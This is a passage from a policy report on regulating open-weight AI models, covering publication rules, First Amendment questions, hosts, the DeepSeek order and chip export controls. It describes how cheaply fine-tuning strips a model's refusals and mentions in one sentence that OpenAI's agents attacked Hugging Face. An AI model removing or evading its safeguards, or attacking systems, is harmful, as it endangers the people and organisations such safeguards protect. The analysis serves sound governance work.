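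Without that exception, a letter ordering an American developer not to publish would rest on a narrow argument. Commerce could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the weights yet because they are still secret when the letter arrives. The developer would reply that posting the weights would itself take them outside the regulations.

Other trade laws are no better suited to controlling model weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that Commerce can put a foreign developer on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to that company, but Americans could still download the company's models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many sanctions, exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and a publisher of weights would surely cite it too.

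### Five possible rules on publication

Legislators who want to regulate the publication of weights must decide what a developer has to do before publishing them. The table lists five options, from loosest to strictest.

| Rule | What the developer must do first | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | No breach is possible; officials learn of problems from misuse |
| Duty to test | Test the model and report the results | Weights appear without a report; a poor test shows only if someone repeats it |
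| Staged release | Offer limited access for a set period | The dates of launch and publication are too close together |
| Licence above a capability line | Get approval if the model is above the line | Weights appear without a licence; a developer that understates its test results is harder to catch |
| Ban | Keep the weights private | Weights appear at all, though an anonymous leak may be hard to trace |

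**No restriction.** On 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's launch, 32 companies and industry organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a statement urging American policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) names 13 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let organisations keep control of their data, and give defenders models comparable to those attackers use. They also warn that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure.

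The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject a prohibition, but their position is compatible with a duty to test. Stout would not restrict the weights and would focus instead on companies that provide access to models, because these companies can see suspicious accounts and requests. He also argues that cheap local models may be the only affordable way to run tasks such as phishing detection on billions of devices.

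The argument about defenders is strong for models that do roughly what existing ones do. It is weaker when a model has a new ability to find software flaws, because attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, who then need time to fix the flaws.

**A duty to test.** The Just Security essay, which responds to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, proposes assessing each model's risks before choosing how to release it, with independent oversight. The assessment would consider how much risk a release adds, which may be little if a comparable model is already public. The added risk also depends on who might misuse the model, since a government may have its own powerful closed model while a small criminal group relies on what it can download.

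Testing is far less burdensome than withholding every model, and outsiders can check the results once the weights are published. But a duty to test does not stop a developer from publishing after a bad result. Lawmakers would also need to specify which results rule out publication, or give an official the power to intervene.

Developers already stage releases voluntarily, as Moonshot did with K3. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This is a good use of the delay because organisations can fix the flaws before everyone has a tool for finding them. A delay is much less useful against biological weapons because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed quickly.

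The first stage can also limit access to selected people. Just Security suggests restricting higher-risk models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers who need the full weights. But each researcher then has a copy that someone could steal or leak, so this stage requires strict security.

A licensing rule would require developers to get official approval before publishing the weights of models above a set capability level. Officials could refuse a release before it happens, and developers of models below that level would carry on as before. It is hard to set a level that developers can apply to their own models, because capability results depend so much on the choice of tasks. A slow or overcautious agency could also delay useful releases.

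China is closest to adopting such a rule. In October, its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. In the United States, Anthropic joined OpenAI in warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware, but Anthropic's draft bill appears to contain no separate rule for open weights.

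Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in early 2025 that would ban exporting AI models, including open-source ones, to China or importing them from it. An American developer could hardly comply with the export ban and still publish weights, because people in China could download them. A complete ban is simple to state and needs no capability test, but it would cover small models that pose little danger. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. A court could probably enforce one against a known American company, but it could do very little about copies of K3 already in circulation.

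For cyber risks, a duty to test combined with a fixed waiting period seems the best of these options, as long as an official or judge can extend the wait after an alarming result. For a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, only a power to refuse publication would address the danger.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, is meant to encourage developers both to publish model weights and to test the models first. Leading developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes giving this protection only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after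 the models pass independent risk evaluations.

Some argue that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around. A published release schedule would make planning easier, and outsiders would notice if a developer missed a date. The obvious penalty would be to withdraw that developer's safe harbour.

The schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to pass a model on time. The law would need to let a company miss a date without penalty if its model failed evaluation, and to define "capable" so that the company couldn't satisfy the duty with an obsolete model. The condition would bind only companies that wanted the safe harbour. Others could still publish untested models, so the proposal could only supplement a rule on dangerous releases.

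### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

Any American rule that stops someone from publishing may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Weights are information that researchers publish, study and build on, which favours protecting them. But nobody writes them by hand or reads ideas in them, and people mostly use them to make a computer do something.

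The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption that began in the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code could be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The decision is not a binding precedent because the court withdrew it in order to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules.

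Other courts reached different conclusions. In Karn v. Department of State (1996), a trial judge rejected a challenge to controls on a disk of encryption source code, reasoning that the government was regulating what the software did rather than the ideas in it. In Junger v. Daley (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the export rules were lawful.

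These cases give a publisher of weights a serious argument but no guarantee of winning. The Bernstein panel relied on people's ability to read source code, and it did not decide whether object code, the version that computers run, is speech. Weights are more like object code than source code because they are harder for people to read.

The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards for a licensing system in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. The agency must act within a short, fixed time, and to prevent publication it must go to court and prove its case there. The court must then decide promptly. Other decisions require standards clear enough that officials cannot refuse permission at will. Judges might demand less of a rule aimed at a model's function, but a legislature would still be wise to include these safeguards to help the rule survive a legal challenge.

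Anthropic's draft bill comes close to this approach because a judge would have to approve an order first. The FRONTIER Act is more legally vulnerable because the Secretary of Commerce could block publication first and leave the developer to bring a constitutional challenge afterwards. A secret capability threshold, like the one in the voluntary federal review, would be especially hard to defend in a compulsory system.

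A foreign developer such as Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights when it publishes from Beijing, but the Supreme Court recognised in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965) that Americans have a right to receive publications from abroad. American users or hosts could therefore challenge a ban on importing K3, if a court accepted that weights were speech.

### Whether a restriction only moves publication abroad

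An American restriction would not bind a developer publishing in Beijing. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models are already the global default for open weights. If the US government stopped Meta from publishing a model, users could download a Chinese one, and the United States would lose influence and business while the capability remained available.

This objection is strongest when a comparable model is already public. A rule can account for this by covering only models clearly more capable than any available for download. Category 4E091 took a similar approach, although it compared models by training compute rather than by dangerous skills.

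Even a temporary delay could help when a model is clearly ahead. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla signed the July statement, so it has an interest in showing that open models are competitive. If the estimate is about right, keeping a leading model's weights private would give defenders roughly four months to prepare before an open model caught up.

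Chinese developers may not keep publishing everything either. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. They also cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which suggests China's concern has a practical basis.

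However, American legislators cannot yet count on China to restrict the release of open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Legislators therefore have to judge whether a restriction of their own is worth having if it only buys time.

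### Whether hosted developers want protection from competition

Restricting open weights would also help companies that sell access to closed models. Stout argues that a ban would give a small group of American firms a legally protected advantage. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls to slow frontier development had come at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Loke and von Thun also thought the companies' safety concerns were at least partly genuine.

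The government's response to K3 added to these suspicions. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of industrial-scale distillation of Fable to make K3, citing information held by the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation attacks that amounted to theft of intellectual property. Stout replies that the alleged misconduct was fraudulent access to a hosted model and use of restricted chips, and that banning open weights would address neither.

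The dates are also a reason to ask for evidence of the distillation claim. Because of the June suspension, customers had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers late in training, or had earlier access.

A company that benefits from a rule can still be right about the danger. People distribute versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that the harm from these versions outweighs their research value.

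Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI signed the July statement in the same month that Axios reported OpenAI's warnings about Chinese open-weight models, so a company can have interests on both sides.

A legislature can reduce the commercial advantage by applying the same capability tests to hosted and open models, using evaluators whom no competitor pays, and covering the cost of testing for small developers. Developers of hosted models should also have to show that they can secure them, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having published the agents' weights.

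## Acting after weights are published: modifiers, hosts and users

After a developer publishes a model's weights, an authority can still regulate the people who store, run, alter or use the copies, but few laws do so yet. The main American measure in force, an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, binds only federal civilian agencies and their contractors. The effect further rules could have depends on how much protection remains in the published copies and how many people can run them without help.

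### What happens to the safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the cost of doing this at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). NIST considers it the best open-weight model so far at hacking. Removing a smaller model's safeguards probably costs much less, because each step of training takes less computing.

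Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced models modified to remove their safeguards. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models. This was the right version to test, since attackers would not use the version trained to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight. Comparing a model with those already available also makes each release easier to justify than the last.

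Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this and standard tests often missed the change. A company that adapts a model for its helpdesk should therefore retest whether the model refuses harmful requests, even if it never meant to change that behaviour.

Removing dangerous material before training seems to give longer-lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this retraining, whereas protections added after training had usually failed within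 a few dozen steps. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

The largest of those attacks took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 1/240,000 of the pre-training compute of Kimi K2. A well-funded group could use far more compute, so the experiment doesn't establish that the protection would hold against a government. Filtering removed dangerous knowledge from the models, but they could still reason about and use such information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

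Filtering worked much less well for Moonshot, which left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and reduced the model's hacking skill only modestly. Biological knowledge is probably easier to isolate, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer would filter out. Moonshot also measured the model as published, before any modifier had tried to train the missing skill back in.

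Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model or make its weights resistant to tampering. Critics object that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, though Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them. For now, a regulator should assume that someone will remove a model's refusals once its weights are published, and should ask the developer how the model performs after somebody has spent a stated amount on removing them.

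### How far open-weight models lag behind

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading hosted models on cyber tasks. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated a lag of about four months in overall capability. The institute's estimate is more useful for a rule on hacking, and Epoch's for a rule that applies to frontier models in general.

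The House committees give an example within the institute's range. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees don't name the developer, which may well compete with Zhipu.

The lag used to be longer. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch finding that open-weight models were roughly 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The earlier and current estimates may use different methods, but a rule designed for a lag of a year or more would now be out of date.

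In a hypothetical example, a hosted model with a new hacking skill goes on sale on 1 January, and the law requires its developer to block misuse. An open-weight model with the same skill appears four to seven months later, between 1 May and 1 August, and anyone can then remove its safeguards.

A rule that binds only hosted models therefore gives companies some months to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. They can use that time especially well if the developer gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a hospital that replaces its software every few years will not be ready by August. Illinois' yearly audit of the hosted developer could also happen after an open-weight model has caught up.

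Such a rule also burdens honest customers. Filters block some harmless security work, and a frustrated customer may move to an open-weight model with no filter. But if Chinese developers have been catching up partly by distilling American models, better account checks on hosted models could lengthen their lag.

### The hardware needed to run a model

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, at least if it is to answer at a useful speed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the calculation is:

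2.8 × 10^12 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip ≈ 9.9

Ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each would hold the weights alone, but Moonshot's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, which requires twelve. Processing text takes additional memory. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. That is far fewer than Moonshot recommends for efficient service.

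Few individuals own 16 of these chips, but many could rent them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, two servers cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. A criminal group could afford that, but it would have to open an account with a cloud company, which gives investigators a starting point.

A patient user could avoid even that. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A computer that read them from a fast drive at 7 gigabytes per second would take about seven seconds per token, or two hours for a 1,000-token answer. That might be tolerable for a single question, but not for an attack that requires thousands of steps.

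A model with 8 billion parameters, by contrast, takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop. People therefore tend to use large models through hosts, but not small ones. A rule on hosts would cover most serious use of K3 today, but would miss a small model that had acquired K3's hacking skills through distillation.

### Download sites

Sites such as Hugging Face store and distribute the weights. US federal law shields websites from most civil claims over material that other people post, though how that protection applies to weights is uncertain. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a site to act on notices of illegal content, but a model that no longer refuses requests is not usually illegal in itself. Neither law requires a site to test a model before listing it.

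Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually release the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. A download site could check each applicant, as some medical databases do. The checks would have to start on the day of release, because they are of little use once unrestricted copies exist.

Legislators could require sites to remove versions of already published models that are advertised as having no safeguards. People could still get them from a site in another country or a file-sharing network, and an uploader could avoid removal by giving a version an innocuous name. Removal would also inconvenience researchers who study these versions. It would probably deter casual users more than anyone willing to spend a few thousand dollars to make their own.

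### Companies that run the model for customers

Even if a modifier has removed K3's refusals, a host can log requests, run classifiers and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Fable 5.

The main frontier laws do not require hosts to do any of this. California's SB 53 covers those who train a model, and the European Commission's power to request a recall covers providers, not companies that run unmodified copies. Under ordinary law, however, American hosts may not deal with people under sanctions, and a host that knowingly helps an attacker can face prosecution.

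Stout's proposal to concentrate on companies that provide access would change this. So would MacCarthy's proposal to make safety tests a condition of access to the American market, since the government would need hosts to refuse untested models. A law could require hosts of the largest models to verify business customers, keep records for a fixed period and screen for the worst requests. Several hosts sell K3 at the same price, so none has much reason to pay for filters unless its competitors must pay for them too.

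Congress could also make hosts liable for harm their customers do. If hosts had to pay for every attack carried out through their services, many would probably stop offering open-weight models, even for harmless work. A narrower rule could hold a host liable only if it ignored a clear warning or failed to keep the required records. This would be fairer, and honest hosts could plan for it more easily.

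An attacker could respond to screening by using a host abroad, or by renting bare servers and installing the model itself. In the second case, the cloud company can see that the customer is using chips, but not what the customer asks the model. Hosts would also lose some customers by screening, because many businesses choose open weights to keep their data away from other companies.

### Modifiers

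The law places few duties on modifiers. A person who removes a model's refusals at home uses far too little computing power to reach the EU's threshold for modifiers or California's threshold for developers. Other laws, such as the EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual nude images, apply to what the modifier builds.

The number of modified models makes supervision difficult. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Most are presumably harmless, and a duty to register or test each one would overwhelm any agency.

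A legislator could instead make the harmful act itself an offence, regardless of how much computing was used. An example would be publishing a version of a frontier model after deliberately removing its protection against weapons requests. But modifiers can publish under false names or not publish at all, so the offence would mainly deter companies and well-known developers, who are also the most likely to comply with a voluntary request.

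### Companies that build on the model

A company that uses an open-weight model in its product is usually easy to find, and it has customers and contracts to lose. In the EU, a company that offers an AI system under its own name has duties that depend on what the system does, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. In the United States, a private company may generally use any Chinese model, unless its government work brings it under a separate restriction.

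American companies use open-weight models widely. Uren (2026) cites figures from the House report, based on OpenRouter's data, showing that 60 per cent of American requests on that marketplace in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that open-weight models accounted for a record 62 per cent of tokens on a similar service run by Vercel on 22 August, and 54 per cent on 25 August. Chinese models also made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year.

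None of these figures measures the share of American businesses that depend on a Chinese model. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, which makes Chinese models' share look high. But OpenRouter's data leaves out companies that run the weights on their own machines, so the committees think it could "drastically understate" the total. Download counts include downloads that may never lead to a product.

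The committees examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day and that the models run on infrastructure in the United States.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models.
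- Anysphere built Composer 2, the coding model in its product Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

All three said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through an API, though the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself.

Running the weights in the United States keeps customers' data off Chinese servers but does not change what the model learned in training. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this argument vague because it applies to any AI system. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies and utilities to ignore security to save money. DoorDash, however, told the committees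 that it treats the model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.

The committees also recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. This would help buyers who have no other way to learn that an American product relies on K2.5. However, it depends on honest suppliers, and a model can pass through several companies under several names, so the last supplier may not know where it came from.

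Public pressure can influence companies' choice of models before any law does. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops its own Grok models, so Anysphere also has a commercial reason to switch and a ready alternative. Airbnb may find it harder to replace a model it has adapted to its own support cases.

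### People who use the model

Criminal law can reach a user who never agreed to any licence, but investigators have to find that person first.

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool was built for penetration testing, in which a company tests its own defences, so a ban on it would also have affected the people who protect banks. If the attacker used a hosted copy of the model, the host may have useful logs, but if the copy was private, investigators would have to rely on traces in the banks' own systems.

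Özcan and colleagues therefore recommend stronger protection at the places an attacker would need to reach. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more strictly for dangerous sequences, and power companies could meet higher cybersecurity standards. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, but they cost money and protect only against dangers people have foreseen.

### The order against DeepSeek

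The United States has treated Chinese open-weight models mainly as a government purchasing problem. A 2018 law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews suppliers that may threaten national security. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that the Department of Homeland Security can exclude a supplier from civilian agencies after the council makes a recommendation. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for their own parts of the government.

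On 24 July 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies not to buy DeepSeek products and to remove those they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency could ask for an exception within 60 days, for example to protect a critical function. DHS will review the order every year.

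The order also affects contractors. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that those with the relevant clause in a civilian contract must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them for the contract. They then have three business days to report anything they find. DHS did not publish the order until 20 October, so some contractors probably broke the ban for nearly three months without knowing it existed.

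Contractors will also have to decide what "implementations" covers. It clearly includes a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It might also include a model distilled from DeepSeek's answers, or even software written with DeepSeek's help. A cautious contractor would report doubtful cases, because the order's wording supports a broad reading.

Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China, collects personal details and could pass a federal employee's questions to the Chinese government. These are good reasons to ban the app, but they do not apply to weights running on an American server. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that the research DHS cited found flaws in the company's iPhone app. The order may still be justified as a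 precaution, but the published case for removing the weights is much weaker than the case for removing the app.

The federal order to remove DeepSeek products from civilian agencies does not restrict private use (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also names no other Chinese developer (CyberScoop, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*), so a contractor could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Kimi K3. New York, Tennessee and Virginia have also restricted government workers' use of DeepSeek. One early state order also barred contractors from using it on state equipment and everyone from using it over state wireless networks (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025).

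### Proposals in Congress

The table shows the legal status of the main American measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force since 24 July 2026 | Removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies and their contractors' federal work |
| State restrictions on DeepSeek | Adopted in several states | Limit its use by government workers and on government equipment |
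| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill | Would prompt sanctions on companies that improperly distil American models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill | Would promote American open models and publicise the risks of rival countries' models |
| House committees' report | Recommendations only | Would extend bans to all Chinese models in federal work and to sensitive infrastructure |

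**Wider purchasing bans.** MeriTalk reports that the No Adversarial AI Act would require an agency to get approval from Congress and the White House budget office before using a Chinese model. The House committees recommended a similar ban in November, which suggests that Congress has not passed the bill. The committees also recommended removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

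The committees compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress first heard warnings about those companies in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace their products. A company can replace a model without sending engineers to remove equipment, but the committees argue that adapted and renamed copies are much harder to trace. This difficulty is a good reason to ask for records now, even if the government never orders a removal. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because a ban would be hardest to enforce against untraceable copies.

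**Sanctions.** Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft cites the Commerce Department's Entity List and the president's emergency economic powers. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* suggests that the bill was among the export-control bills the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in April. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, in an advisory on distillation, but the advisory imposes no penalty.

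Zhipu is on the Entity List, but anyone can still download its latest model. Emergency sanctions could have more effect on Moonshot's K3. If the president barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, large commercial hosts could no longer sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, and the largest American ones would probably drop the model. They could argue in court that the exemption for informational materials protects them, but few would want to be the first to try.

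Smaller hosts need no such agreement and might continue, as might companies that run free weights themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a rule against payments would not have affected them.

**American alternatives.** The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress on 1 September but does not appear to have become law. It would promote the use of qualifying open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, though businesses would not have to heed these warnings. Global Times calls this combination of promotion and warnings a double standard.

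The House committees want to go further and help build the models. Their proposed national initiative would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training, with federal agencies as early customers. Uren supports the idea because he thinks Chinese models are better than the ones Meta, Nvidia and others already publish. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist any scheme that lets competitors train on their models' answers.

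A good American alternative could draw companies such as Airbnb away from Chinese models more effectively than a ban, since they chose those models for price and flexibility. It would reduce dependence on China but not misuse. If an American open-weight model were as good at hacking as Zhipu's, an attacker could download it just as easily and remove its safeguards just as cheaply.

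## Limiting developers through chips and rented computing

The United States can hold back a developer such as Moonshot without its cooperation only by controlling access to chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that train frontier models, and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. The companies that sell, move or rent out the hardware are responsible for getting a licence. They usually want to keep their American suppliers, so they have a reason to comply even if Moonshot ignores the US government.

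The same chip can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. A chip shortage limits how much computing a developer can use for training, experiments and serving customers. It does not make the developer test its models for hacking skills, filter its training data or keep the weights private, and it has no effect on a model that is already public.

### Which chips need a licence

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score 15,832, above the control list's main threshold of 4,800, so both need a licence for export to China.

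The first controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them from 17 November 2023 through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. This requirement was thrown into doubt in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed a year later that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

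President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the new policy to AMD's MI325X and similar chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export these chips to China. It now judges each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions, including proving that American buyers have enough supply, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. A laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The conditions BIS lists concern the chips and their users, and none covers testing or publishing models.

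Licensing records that a House committee chair released on 19 November show how far the policy went on paper. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Tencent's were all H200s, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the calculation would be:

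150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Tencent could then reach 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold for a frontier model, in less than three weeks. However, none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, but a very poor measure of the chips Chinese developers have.

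On 23 November, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more American chips but does not take away those it already has.

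### The rule on rented computing

A Chinese developer that cannot buy restricted chips can rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers without shipping them any hardware.

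The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule filed on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts this business. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is a combined 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Exporters also count as knowing if they are aware that such use is highly probable.

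| Who | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Sellers of chips and servers | Obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers; get a licence if covered companies will have access above the threshold; otherwise warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one |
| Data centres outside the US | Check customers' ownership; get a licence before putting covered chips to a restricted use; for services already above the threshold, get one within 90 days |
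| Suppliers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Get a licence for advanced chips whoever will use them, unless the recipient is US-headquartered, in which case the supplier reports the transaction |
| Chinese developers that rent | No duty to screen anyone, but they may lose access if the data centre has no licence |

If a data centre does not provide enough information about its customers, the seller must presume that it serves restricted ones until the seller can resolve the doubt. This puts the burden on the party most able to refuse a sale. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a developer cannot avoid it simply by hiring a foreign company to do the training.

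The rules, as Jones Day describes them, could also affect American developers that run their own models in foreign data centres for Chinese-owned customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that select posts on social media, are exempt.

By The National Law Review's calculation, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

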